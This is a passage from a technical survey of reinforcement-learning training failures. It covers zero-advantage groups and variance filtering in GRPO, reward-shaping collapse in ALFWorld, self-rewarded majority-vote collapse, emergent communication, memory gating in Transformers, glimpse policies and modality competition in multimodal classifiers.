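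### Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward

In a zero-advantage group, every response gets the same reward. For success rate p and group size G, the expected share of such groups is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Using the average success rate across prompts as p can badly underestimate this share. Suppose the policy solves half of its prompts 5 percent of the time and the other half 95 percent of the time. At G = 4, the formula gives 12.5 percent for the average success rate of 50 percent, but the actual share is 81 percent, because the formula gives 81 percent for each half of the prompts.

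Nie and colleagues proved that when success rates vary between prompts, groups in which every response succeeds or every response fails are at least as common as implied by the average success rate. With two responses per group, they measured a share of 90 percent, compared with 56 percent calculated from the average. The model never solved 57.5 percent of the prompts and always solved 22.5 percent.

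Larger groups help, though the benefit grows slowly with group size when prompts are very easy or very hard. In the example, doubling the group size to eight lowers the share from 81 to 66 percent. Nie and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model that initially solved 25.5 percent of school mathematics problems. After 200 updates with advantages measured from the group average, it solved 28.4 percent with groups of four and 81.7 percent with groups of eight.

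They also tried a fixed advantage of +1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one, which produces an update even when all the answers are wrong. On average, lowering the probability of the sampled wrong answers raises the probability of a right one. This rule reached 73.8 percent with groups of four and 85.8 percent with groups of eight.

The size of the average gradient does not explain this result. For p = 0.25 and G = 4, the fixed rule's expected gradient is only 1.4 times that of the group-average rule. A third rule had a smaller expected gradient than the group-average rule but still gave a weak signal in uniform groups, and it reached 45.9 percent. Nie and colleagues conclude that the share of groups that produce any signal matters more than the signal's average strength. They measured only accuracy, so the results don't show whether the models' answers had become less dependent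 on the question.

### The signal-to-noise account of template collapse

Wang and colleagues propose that template collapse happens when the reward signal is too weak compared with the rest of the update. They divide the update for a prompt into three parts:

update = signal + task noise + regularisation

The signal comes from real differences in quality between attempts at the same prompt. Task noise comes from chance in sampling and the environment. Regularisation is the combined gradient of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, neither of which depends on the reward.

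For a prompt x, with reward R and reasoning z, the reward gradient has an upper limit:

size of task gradient ≤ √Var(R | x) · √E[‖∇ log π(z | x)‖²]

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product cannot exceed the product of its factors' root-mean-square sizes. In the two-action example, the reward variance is Δ²σ′(c) and the mean squared gradient is σ′(c), so the limit is Δσ′(c), which exactly equals the reward gradient.

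Whether low reward variance lets regularisation dominate depends on why the variance fell. Regularisation can dominate if Δ is small, because only the reward gradient shrinks, but if the policy has become certain, the regularisation gradients shrink too, as they do in any saturated policy. Which of these happens in a language model has to be measured.

Wang and colleagues sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. The task gradient rose steadily with the variance while the regularisation gradient stayed about the same, so regularisation's share of the update was largest on the lowest-variance prompts. They describe those prompts inconsistently, writing in the text that the task gradient nearly vanishes there, but in a figure caption that a substantial gradient persists and carries almost no useful signal. PPO could produce such a gradient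 because its learned value estimates can give different advantages to attempts that earned the same reward.

The account explains less convincingly why regularisation would erase the response to the prompt. The starting model's reasoning already depends on the prompt, so a pull toward that model should help preserve the dependence. An appendix to the same paper proves that if the policy stays close enough to the starting model on every prompt, the mutual information between prompt and reasoning also stays close to its starting value.

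The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause. It increases the variety of reasoning within each prompt, and if the total variety across prompts rises by less, the reasoning must depend less on the prompt. Wang and colleagues also prove that if a fraction α of the reasoning comes from a template that is the same for every prompt, at most 1 − α of the original mutual information remains. Neither result proves that training produces such a template.

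### Filtering prompts by reward variance

The proposed remedy updates only on prompts whose attempts earned clearly different rewards. The algorithm ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, usually 90 percent. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, it keeps only the first two. It discards both the reward gradients and the regularisation gradients of the other six.

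Wang and colleagues tested this on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), FrozenLake (a slippery grid with holes), mathematics questions and Countdown (an arithmetic game). Each entry gives the highest percentage success rate during training, first without the filter and then with it.

| Algorithm and model size | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Mathematics | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 3 billion | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
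| DAPO, 3 billion | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO, 3 billion | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, 3 billion | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |
| PPO, 0.5 billion | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
| PPO, 1.5 billion | 17.0 → 23.2 | 36.5 → 38.1 | 80.3 → 87.3 | 56.6 → 58.2 |
| PPO, 7 billion | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |

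The gains show no clear trend with model size. They were largest on Sokoban, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also improved, from 24.4 to 43.2 percent. A vision-language model given images improved even more on FrozenLake, from 19.5 to 79.0 percent. Many of the other differences are too small to interpret, because each test used only 512 problems, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points for a score near 50 percent. Picking the best checkpoint adds further uncertainty.

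In one comparison on Sokoban, spreading the attempts over more prompts helped about as much as the filter did. Every update used 128 attempts. With 8 prompts and 16 attempts at each, the filter raised success from 15.6 to 23.6 percent. With 32 prompts and 4 attempts at each, the model reached 24.2 percent without the filter and 27.4 percent with it.

To test whether reward variance was responsible, Wang and colleagues trained four Sokoban models, each on a different quarter of the prompts in every batch, ranked by reward variance. The two quarters with the highest variance gave success rates of 21.1 and 19.5 percent, and the two with the lowest gave 10.7 and 11.0 percent. Estimated mutual information was 0.95 for the top quarter and 0.73 for the bottom one. This is the best evidence in the paper that reward variance affects both performance and dependence on the prompt.

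Two other results from the paper fit the account less well. When the model trained only on the half of the prompts with the lowest variance, it reached 29 percent, compared with 44 percent for the highest-variance half and 17 percent for all prompts. If low-variance updates cause the damage, training on them alone should have been worse than training on everything. In another test, the model trained on every prompt but used only the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 percent while the mutual-information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20, so better performance does not require greater dependence on the prompt.

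High variance can also come from luck. When Wang and colleagues made FrozenLake's moves more random, the filter kept its advantage up to 50 percent randomness but lost it at 80 to 100 percent. The filter also helps little if all prompts have similar variances, since it then discards useful data. In one GRPO run on FrozenLake, the standard deviation of the variances was 0.33 times their mean, and filtering lowered success by 5 percentage points. In two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.29, but three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

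Filtering discards uniform groups, while the fixed advantage of Nie and colleagues lets the policy learn from them. Both can improve training because they increase the share of the update that depends on the reward.

### Adding rewards to make attempts differ

A designer can also change the reward so that fewer groups are uniform. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter voice agent to handle customer requests such as changing a booking. The agent listened to a simulated caller and used software tools to read and change a database. It received a reward only if it completed the whole task correctly.

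With four attempts per task, rewards differed within only 16 percent of groups. If every task were equally hard, this would mean a success rate of about 4 percent. Fan and colleagues then added 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one, and the share of groups with differing rewards rose to 99.6 percent. In their example, four failed attempts that would all have earned 0 instead earn 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10.

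These rewards also encouraged the agent to attend to the caller's speech. Before training, it got a name, number or similar detail wrong in 32 percent of spoken attempts, compared with 2 percent of text attempts. A tool call with a misheard order number fails, so the per-turn reward favours attempts in which the agent heard the number correctly.

After training, the agent's success rate on a separate voice benchmark rose from 24 to 53 percent, and its rate of recovery from mishearing rose from 42 to 62 percent. Fan and colleagues report no benchmark score for an agent trained only on the final outcome, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from the per-turn rewards.

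### When a small reward takes over

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even small bonuses can produce large advantages. For the four failed attempts above, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.148, so the advantages are about 1.2, −1.5, 0.5 and −0.2. Bonuses ten times smaller would give the same advantages. This helps if the bonuses measure progress on the task but can do serious harm if they do not.

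*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, by independent researcher Wang (2026), studies such a case in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Before acting, the agent had to predict part of its next observation, such as its location. At each step it earned 0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φ is prediction accuracy, from 0 to 1. These rewards added up to at most 0.1 over an episode, while success earned 10.

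In a group where every attempt fails, the prediction reward can supply most of the remaining differences. If s is the unweighted prediction reward, s̄ its average and σₛ its standard deviation, the advantage is then

0.1·(s − s̄) / (0.1·σₛ) = (s − s̄)/σₛ

Standardisation cancels the weight of 0.1. Wang's training code also compared individual steps rather than whole attempts, with up to 200 steps in a group. The largest possible standardised value is 1.5 in a group of four but about 14 in a group of 200. The measured advantages reached magnitudes of 7 to 9 and showed no trend as the weight varied from 0.01 to 0.1.

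In ALFWorld, every run that kept the prediction reward throughout training and divided by the standard deviation collapsed, unless Wang added a safeguard such as removing the groups in which every attempt failed. The agents predicted their next observation perfectly, used all 50 available steps and never completed a task. Success fell to zero by update 30 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, update 85 for the one with 4 billion and update 65 for the one with 8 billion. According to Wang, familiar situations are the easiest to predict, and as the agent stays in them, it succeeds less often, more groups fail completely, and the prediction reward has more influence on training.

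Changes to the 4-billion-parameter setup support this explanation. The scores are averages over the last six tests in training.

| Training setup | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, all-failed groups removed | 39.6% |
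| Random reward with the same variance | 23.4% |

Removing either the division or the groups in which every attempt failed prevented the collapse. The random reward did substantial harm but didn't drive success to zero, because the agent could not learn to increase that reward. This is separate evidence that noise in low-signal groups can damage training, as the account of template collapse assumes. Most of these setups were run only once, and the standard error was about 3.4 points, so the top few scores are indistinguishable.

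The division had to be removed before an agent collapsed. When Wang removed it from one that had already collapsed, success stayed at zero in all 11 later tests.

Wang also made prediction an extra task, which the model learned from the correct text instead of from a reward. Three runs with 4-billion-parameter models ended at 69.3, 63.5 and 50.0 percent. Shuffled predictions worked about as well, so the gain did not come from learning to predict the world.

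In an 8-billion-parameter model, the effect of the same extra task varied widely between runs. One run fell to zero success within 20 updates and stayed there for the remaining 130. Its responses shrank from 179 to 36 tokens, its entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03, and every prediction followed the required format. Another run also fell to zero, but it recovered after three tests and reached 85.0 percent success in the final evaluation, compared with 45.0 percent for ordinary GRPO. A third was at 71.9 percent success before it dropped to zero around update 85.

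The prediction task was not part of the reward in these runs, so dividing by the standard deviation could not have amplified it. Wang attributes the collapse to the prediction task, which kept training the model while failed groups supplied no gradient for the main task. Halving the prediction task's weight prevented collapse in the run that had failed first, which supports this explanation, but three runs are too few to show how often collapse happens. Wang did not test whether the collapsed agents' actions still depended on their observations, though the agents' short responses with very low entropy suggest that this dependence had weakened.

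### When situations compete for shared weights

An update based entirely on correct rewards can still weaken the policy's response to one situation. Schaul and colleagues named this problem *ray interference* in 2019. It occurs only when learning in one situation worsens performance in another and the policy learns slowly in situations where it performs badly.

In their two-context problem, the shared bias pushes both contexts toward the same action. If the policy succeeds with probability J₁ in the first context and J₂ in the second, then

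dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is the effect of the context's own gradient, and the second is that of the other context's gradient through the shared bias. At J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.5, J₁ falls at a rate of 0.006 while J₂ rises at 0.10. The policy gets worse in the first context even though training rewards the right action there. J₁ starts to recover only once the policy has nearly mastered the second context and that context's gradient fades.

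Schaul and colleagues use the term *winner-take-all* for a region where only one context improves. More than half of the possible starting points with a low success rate in both contexts lie in such a region. With eight contexts, the policy typically learned a few together and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Giving each context separate parameters eliminated the plateaus, as did training on uniformly random actions.

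These experiments used simple choice problems. Schaul and colleagues suggested that ray interference might explain plateaus in Atari games but did not test this, and they noted that many complex tasks show no plateaus.

Ray interference delays learning, but later work found cases where shared weights lead to lasting collapse. In the abstention study, losses on hard questions stopped a small model from answering easy ones. Ding analysed a case where the reward stops correcting errors, because a language model earns it by agreeing with its own majority answer.

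Ding's theory starts from N problems with two possible answers, + and −. The model answers + to problem i with probability σ(zᵢ), where

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ belongs to one problem, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the coupling. With three attempts per problem, a reward for agreeing with the majority pushes z in proportion to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), with p = σ(z)

so each problem moves toward the answer it already favours. If half of the problems favour each answer equally strongly, their pushes on v cancel.

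A small shift in v can upset this balance. Suppose the problems start at z = +0.5 and z = −0.5, and a random change in v raises every z by 0.1. The problems now at +0.6 push z up with a strength of 0.067, while those at −0.4 push it down with only 0.047, so v keeps moving in the same direction. If the problems start at z = ±2, they push v back instead, because F falls as confidence rises there. The effect reverses at |z| = 1.32, where the model gives its more likely answer 79 percent of the time.

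Collapse therefore depends on a race. Because each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, a larger set of problems takes longer to become confident, which gives v more time to grow. If the problems start at ±a, collapse begins at about

N = K / (λ²·ln[F(1.32)/F(a)])

where K depends weakly on the amount of noise and was about 2.6 in Ding's simulations. For a = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 this gives roughly 510 problems, close to the simulated value of 536. As λ increased from 0.035 to 0.28, the simulated threshold fell from 5,750 problems to 60.

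In the simulated runs that collapsed, the self-assessed reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50. The model gave the same answer to every problem, so its answers always agreed with each other and half of them were correct. Problems that started beyond |z| = 1.32 never collapsed, even with much longer training.

The theory could explain an earlier result that Ding cites, in which self-rewarded training of language models was stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. Ding tested a small Transformer that compared sums of digits, not a pretrained language model. Larger training sets and less confident starting models did make collapse more likely. But predictions based on the initial network were right in only 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, partly because the coupling between problems changed during training.

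Ding also added a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. In the Transformer, the bonus prevented collapse to a single answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The answers still varied with the input, but they followed features unrelated to the task.

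## Inputs that carry no information until the agent uses them

The inputs in the earlier sections carried useful information from the start, but training failed to use it. Other inputs become informative only through learning. Messages between agents help only after the sender has learned to vary them with the situation. A network's memory helps only after the network has learned to store what it will need, and a narrow camera view helps most after the agent has learned where to point it. In each case, one learned part produces the information and another uses it, and the reward gradient on each depends on how well the other works.

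By contrast, the bricklayer's damage signal was uninformative only because the careers never reached the damage levels it indicates.

### Why a listener can keep ignoring messages

Suppose a speaker sees x, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and sends a message that matches x with probability σ(s). A listener sees only the message and chooses an action that matches it with probability σ(l). Both agents earn 1 if the action matches x and 0 otherwise. The action matches x if both agents match what they see or if neither does, so the expected reward is

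J = σ(s)·σ(l) + (1 − σ(s))·(1 − σ(l))

and the gradients are

∂J/∂s = σ′(s)·(2σ(l) − 1)  and  ∂J/∂l = σ′(l)·(2σ(s) − 1)

If the listener ignores the message, l is zero and σ(l) is one half. Both messages then earn the same reward on average, so each has an advantage of zero and the speaker's gradient vanishes. If the speaker sends random messages, s is zero and the listener's gradient vanishes, because x is equally likely to be +1 after either message.

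With s and l both at zero, the agents are at a saddle point, like the pathway with v = w = 0 in the worked example. Unlike that pathway, they still receive random updates, because the listener sometimes guesses right by luck and the update then reinforces whatever message the speaker happened to send. These updates move s and l off the saddle, and the exact gradients then make them grow, so in this balanced game the ignored channel is only a temporary plateau.

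Escape is much harder when the listener has a good default action. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that if one action is clearly best without messages, the listener should ignore messages that are only slightly informative. For example, let x be +1 in 80 percent of cases, and let the message match x with probability q. After message −1, the gradient on the listener's score for action +1 is proportional to

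0.8·(1 − q) − 0.2·q = 0.8 − q

Training makes the listener more likely to choose +1 even after message −1, unless the message is right more than 80 percent of the time. As the listener settles on +1 after both messages, the choice of message has less effect on the reward, and the speaker's gradient shrinks. Exact gradients would still strengthen a weak code, but slowly. An entropy bonus on the messages can weaken the code instead, because it keeps pushing the speaker toward random messages while the reward gradient fades. Eccles and colleagues note that such bonuses are often crucial for exploration.

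### Losses that start communication

Early work on learned communication often ran into this problem. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) gives the randomness of early messages and actions as a main reason policy-gradient training failed in its environment. In 2019, Eccles and colleagues added a separate loss for each agent.

The speaker's loss favours messages that vary widely overall but are fairly predictable in any one situation. It maximises

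λ·H(M) − (H(M|X) − H*)²

where M is the message, X is the speaker's experience so far, λ is a weight and H* is a target, usually about half the largest possible entropy. Maximising mutual information directly gave poor solutions, possibly because the gradient becomes infinite when the situation fully determines the message.

The listener's loss compares the listener's action probabilities with an estimate of what they would be without the messages, and favours a large difference. Neither loss refers to the task, and most ways of satisfying them earn little reward. They are meant to get the agents to use the channel at all, so that the reward can then improve how they use it.

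Eccles and colleagues tested the losses on two tasks. In the first, each agent saw one handwritten digit and the listener had to name the sum, which it could do one time in ten without help. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find treasure but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search several tunnels. The researchers counted communication as useful if the final reward exceeded 0.2 on the digit task or 13 on Treasure Hunt. The Treasure Hunt threshold was the highest result in 50 runs without a communication channel. Each row covers 50 runs per task.

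| Added loss | Digits, runs with useful communication | Treasure Hunt, runs with useful communication | Treasure Hunt, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.5 |
| Speaking | 98% | 84% | 14.2 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.9 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.1 |

During training on the digits, Eccles and colleagues also calculated how much reward each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel, given the other's current behaviour. Without the added losses, both gains stayed low throughout. With the listening loss, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed, while with the speaking loss the listener's rose first. This directly supports the circular account, because changing one agent created the learning signal for the other.

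Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener did not help, and none of the 50 runs on the digit task with this reward produced useful communication. Eccles and colleagues explain that the message that most influences a given listener may have nothing to do with what the speaker sees.

The two losses get the agents to communicate, but not to communicate well. In a typical successful Treasure Hunt run, the speaker reported on only the rightmost tunnel and left the other agent to search the other tunnels.

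### Teams of language models

Language models already share a language, so a team of them does not start at this saddle point, but one agent's contribution can still fade during training.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a team in which a planning agent sets intermediate goals and a reasoning agent carries them out. They measured a step's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the probabilities for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with a multi-turn version of GRPO, the reasoning agent's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. The agent often returned blanks or repeated the plan. The trained team averaged 52.0 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1 percent for a single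 agent trained with GRPO.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns, so each turn of a successful two-turn attempt gets twice the weight of a turn in a successful four-turn attempt. Early in training, attempts with a passive agent tended to be shorter, so success reinforced them more strongly. They also say that short attempts receive a smaller penalty when they fail, but their formula implies a larger one. The bias toward short attempts should therefore come only from the successes.

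The remedy removes the division, adds a bonus based on each step's measured influence, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier output and start again. The average score rose to 58.4 percent, and both agents' influence grew during training. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, the full method scored 52.3 percent. The score fell to 47.9 percent with the division restored and to 45.3 percent without the influence bonus.

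Training only the speaker removes the circular problem. Chaudhuri and Ghosh (*Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, 2026) gave each of several speakers one view of a scene and asked for a message of about 60 words. A frozen listener with no images then answered a question from the messages. The speakers' reward was the probability the listener assigned to the right answer. On questions that required at least one view, training raised accuracy from 28.7 percent to 34.7 percent, close to the 38.7 percent of a single model that saw every view. Another way of dividing credit between the speakers reached 35.2 percent, but its messages averaged 108 words.

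When Chaudhuri and Ghosh added training questions that a model could answer without any view, the version that had reached 35.2 percent fell to 27.2 percent, slightly below its level before training. Its accuracy on the added type of question rose from 47.6 to 55.1 percent. When the listener can answer without help, the messages have little effect on the reward, so training can reinforce messages that contributed nothing. This resembles the game in which the listener has a good default action, although here the listener cannot learn to ignore the speakers.

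Weak communication is also common in practice. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes 456 records of language-model teams with a communication failure. An agent contributed little or nothing in 186 of them, and the team accepted weak reasoning or made poor use of strong evidence in 156. An agent failed to pass on relevant information clearly in only 29. The counts do not show whether training caused any of these failures.

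### Memory that the network must both write and read

Take again the delivery robot that reads an order before it enters a long corridor. Unless its choice of lane preserves the order, the network has to remember it. Let x be the order, w the weight that writes it into memory and v the weight that reads the memory at the turn. If the memory keeps a fraction f of its content from one step to the next, the order's contribution to the output after T steps is

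v·w·f^T·x

As in the worked example, neither weight can change while the other is zero. The delay shrinks both gradients further. With f = 0.95 and T = 100 steps, f^T is 0.006.

The weight that writes to memory and the weight that reads from it belong to one network, so the gradient can pass directly from reading to writing, which it cannot do between separately trained agents. But this gradient still vanishes if the network does not read its memory.

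A policy that reacts only to the present is an easy place for training to settle. The current observation usually has a shorter pathway to the output and may already earn most of the reward. Reading an untrained memory can also do harm. Suppose the policy favours the right action with a score of 2, and the memory contributes only noise with a variance of 1, read with a small weight v. On average, the probability of the right action changes by

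½·σ″(2)·v² ≈ −0.04·v²

Training therefore reduces v, and the gradient for writing shrinks with it.

In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Parisotto, Song and colleagues changed how a memory network starts training. They used a Transformer, which keeps a record of its past activations and learns which parts to retrieve. Even before training, this record contains traces of past observations, which should make it easier for the network to learn to store information.

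The standard Transformer failed on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. It scored 5.0 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a human 100. An LSTM, an older type of memory network, scored 99.3. Parisotto and colleagues raised the Transformer's score to 107.0 by rearranging its layers so that the current observation could pass through the whole network unchanged. Replacing the skip connections with learned gates raised it to 117.6. A gated network with fewer parameters than the ungated one still scored 111.5, so the parameters that the gates add do not explain the whole gain.

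Each gate starts at about σ(−2) = 0.12, so at first a layer mostly passes on its input and adds little from memory. A gate at 0.12 weakens the gradient passing through it but does not block it. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the agent learns to react to the present before it learns to use its memory. In a maze task that required memory, ten runs with this starting value learned much faster than ten in which the gates began about half open. Every run drew its other training settings at random, which adds noise to the comparison.

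These results show that gates and their starting values can help, but not that they solved the problem of learning to write to memory and read from it at the same time. The standard Transformer scored close to a random policy over the whole set, which includes tasks that need little memory, so its failure points more to general instability than to unused memory. The results also suggest that starting with a reactive policy is harmless if the network keeps enough gradient to learn to use its memory later.

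### Learning where to look

An agent that chooses where to look shapes its own input. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that receives an image as four glimpses, each sharp at its centre and coarse toward the edges. The first glimpse is always at the centre of the image. After each glimpse, the network updates a memory of the image, and a policy head turns that memory into probabilities for 4,096 possible next locations. The policy's reward is how much the next glimpse reduces the network's error on a labelled task. The labels also train the vision layers and the memory directly.

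The network that classifies images and the policy that chooses where it looks depend on each other less than a speaker and a listener do, because glimpses at random locations also carry information. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a network trained and tested with random locations classified 63.7 percent of images correctly. The same network classified 66.3 percent correctly when a trained policy chose the locations. Training the network and policy together raised accuracy by a further 2.2 points, to 68.5 percent.

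In these networks, Hassler and colleagues let the policy gradient train only the policy head, because it severely damaged the shared memory and vision layers when it reached them. After 75 passes through ImageNet, accuracy was 61.6 percent with this restriction and 25.5 percent without it. Poor choices of where to look explain little of this gap, because the two networks already scored 52.1 and 21.4 percent after the first glimpse, which the policy does not choose.

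The policy gradient that one choice of location sends into the memory has an upper limit:

size of gradient ≤ (λ/B)·|r|·‖J‖·√2·(1 − π)

Here λ is the weight of the policy loss, B is the batch size, r is the standardised reward, J measures how sensitive the location scores are to the memory, and π is the probability of the chosen location. If the policy gives one location a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, then for rewards of the same size, choosing the unlikely location produces a gradient 99 times as large as choosing the likely one. A nearly certain policy therefore produces almost no gradient most of the time and occasionally a large one.

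Measurements on the networks without the block agreed with this. Between 0.2 and 1.4 percent of the sampled choices, all made on images where the policy was still undecided, accounted for 34 to 55 percent of the summed gradient. On ImageNet, the sensitivity ‖J‖ grew about 170-fold during training, compared with 21-fold with the block. In the most extreme batch across the datasets, the policy gradient was 140 times as large as the gradient from the labels. The two gradients typically pointed in unrelated directions.

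Low-precision arithmetic made the problem worse on ImageNet. The location scores grew so large that the highest ones sometimes rounded to the same value, and many ordinary choices then produced large gradients too. But performance also fell on two tasks that used more precise arithmetic, so rounding was not the only cause.

In ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, the network must label every part of an image, and the scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions. Hassler and colleagues tried two repairs that let the policy gradient through but keep the policy from becoming too certain. One replaces the policy head with a single layer of 129 parameters, which limits ‖J‖. The other adjusts an entropy bonus to hold the policy's entropy near 3.5 nats, the entropy of a uniform choice among about 33 locations.

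| Policy gradient into the shared layers | ImageNet | ADE20K | COCO-Stuff | Digits among clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 61.6 | 24.3 | 24.9 | 99.3 |
| Not blocked | 25.5 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 98.8 |
| Not blocked, small head | 61.4 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 95.1 |
| Not blocked, entropy target | 61.9 | 23.8 | 23.5 | 99.3 |

With either repair, performance mostly recovered even though the shared layers received a steady policy gradient, often larger than in the failing networks. The policy gradient is therefore not harmful in itself, and the failures more likely came from it arriving in bursts. Each repair was run only once per dataset.

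Other changes helped less. Making the policy loss ten times weaker delayed the decline on ADE20K by about eight passes through the data but did not prevent it. Limiting the size of each update did not prevent it either. In an earlier set of ImageNet runs, accuracy was 24.4 percent with the limit, 23.1 percent without it, and 49.0 percent when the gradient was blocked. Hassler and colleagues did not establish why the policy becomes so certain or which property of the bursts causes the damage.

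The chosen locations still depended on the image, so the policy's response was not flat. The study adds a second danger of saturation. Besides starving the layers behind it of gradient, a nearly certain policy can disrupt them when it occasionally makes an unlikely choice.

### Separate training signals for each part

Messages, memory and gaze each involve two parts that affect each other's reward gradient. One part can start learning if it receives a training signal that does not depend on the other. The speaking and listening losses provide this signal for messages, and labels provide it for the vision network. A listener that uses a frozen language model does not need the signal because it can interpret messages from the beginning.

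The evidence for this circular explanation is strongest for messages. Eccles and colleagues compared 50 runs per condition that differed only in the added losses, and measured what each agent could gain from the channel. Hassler and colleagues' comparison isolates the harm caused by the policy gradient, but their vision network could learn from random glimpses, so the deadlock was never complete. For memory, the explanation rests mainly on the mathematics, because Parisotto and colleagues compared architectures without measuring how the network learned to write or read.

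## Networks with and without an alternative pathway

A pathway that receives almost no gradient does not always leave the policy with a flat response. If another connection carries the same input to the output, the policy can still respond to that input. Four designs differ in what surrounds the weak pathway of the worked example:

- a single pathway and a bias: z = b + v·w·x
- a competing pathway with another input, y: z = U·y + v·w·x
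- a parallel route for the same input: z = b + c·x + v·w·x
- an extra branch with a gate α and a weight k, whose work the main weight c can reproduce: z = b + (c + α·k)·x

The last two formulas have the same form because a single weight can reproduce any product of weights. In larger networks the two designs can differ. A skip connection around several nonlinear layers gives an input a second route, but it cannot copy what those layers compute.

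### A single pathway and a bias

With this design, the reward curve rises toward 0.8, the value of the best constant action, and stays near that level. It then rises toward 1 only if the policy learns to use x.

The policy cannot get the missing 0.2 of reward by using any other input, so recovery depends mainly on whether it samples the right action at x = −1 often enough before the run ends.

### A competing pathway

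In the two-input example, the reward curve levels off near 0.9. With a more reliable substitute, it levels off closer to 1, and training can look finished. To recover, the policy has to try the right action when the two inputs disagree.

Joint training can badly hold back one input in a classifier. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, built a data set from ImageNet in which each example has three different photographs from the same class. Each photograph has its own encoder, and a single linear layer classifies the combined features, an arrangement called *late fusion*. The first two photographs come from small pools, each with 1 percent of the images, or about 13 per class. The third comes from a pool with 99 percent of the images.

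| Encoder's pool of images | Accuracy when trained alone | Accuracy inside the joint network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 99% | 74.4% | 2.6% |

The joint network scored 14.3 percent, far below the 74.4 percent that its best encoder reaches alone. Burenko and Vetrov suggest that the network reached zero training loss before any encoder had learned useful features. A network can quickly memorise 13 photographs per class, which leaves little error to train the third encoder.

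One small pool was enough to damage the encoders with larger pools. With pools of 1, 30 and 69 percent, all three encoders scored about 6 percent inside the joint network, although the two with larger pools reached 63.8 and 71.9 percent alone. Joint training can work well even when it weakens every encoder somewhat. With three equal pools, each encoder scored about 53 percent inside the network and 65 percent alone, but the joint network reached 87.1 percent.

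The 2.6 percent figure comes from passing the encoder's features through its own part of the joint network's final layer, so a poor final layer could make good features look useless. Du, Teng and colleagues ruled this out in a similar case in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) by training a new linear classifier on each frozen encoder. Their networks recognised human actions from video frames and from optical flow, which records how the image moves. The flow encoder scored 75.0 percent when trained alone. After joint training, it scored 48.1 percent when a linear layer combined the inputs and 7.7 percent when an attention layer did. The encoder for video frames lost only about 2 points in both cases.

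### Joint or separate training

One remedy is to train each encoder separately and average their outputs. On recordings of actors expressing emotions, Burenko and Vetrov's joint network scored 56.7 percent, while a pair of separately trained sound and video networks scored 71.1 percent.

Separate training fails when the answer depends on a combination of inputs. In a hateful meme, for example, the picture and the caption may each be harmless alone. On a benchmark of such memes, Burenko and Vetrov's joint network did better than separately trained ones. It scored 72.4 percent, though, only slightly above the 71.3 percent of a network given only the text.

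To choose between the two, Du and colleagues suggest training the encoders separately, freezing them, and training one linear layer on their combined features. If this layer does better than averaging the encoders' separate outputs, interaction between the inputs is useful. In that case, they recommend joint training with an extra loss that keeps each encoder's features close to those it learned when trained alone.

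Adding an input late may not work as well as training on it from the start. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found that early training affected whether a network learned to combine its inputs, even when they were equally informative, such as the two images of a stereo camera. The paper advises against training on one input first and attaching pretrained encoders for the others later, because the result misses information that exists only in the combination.

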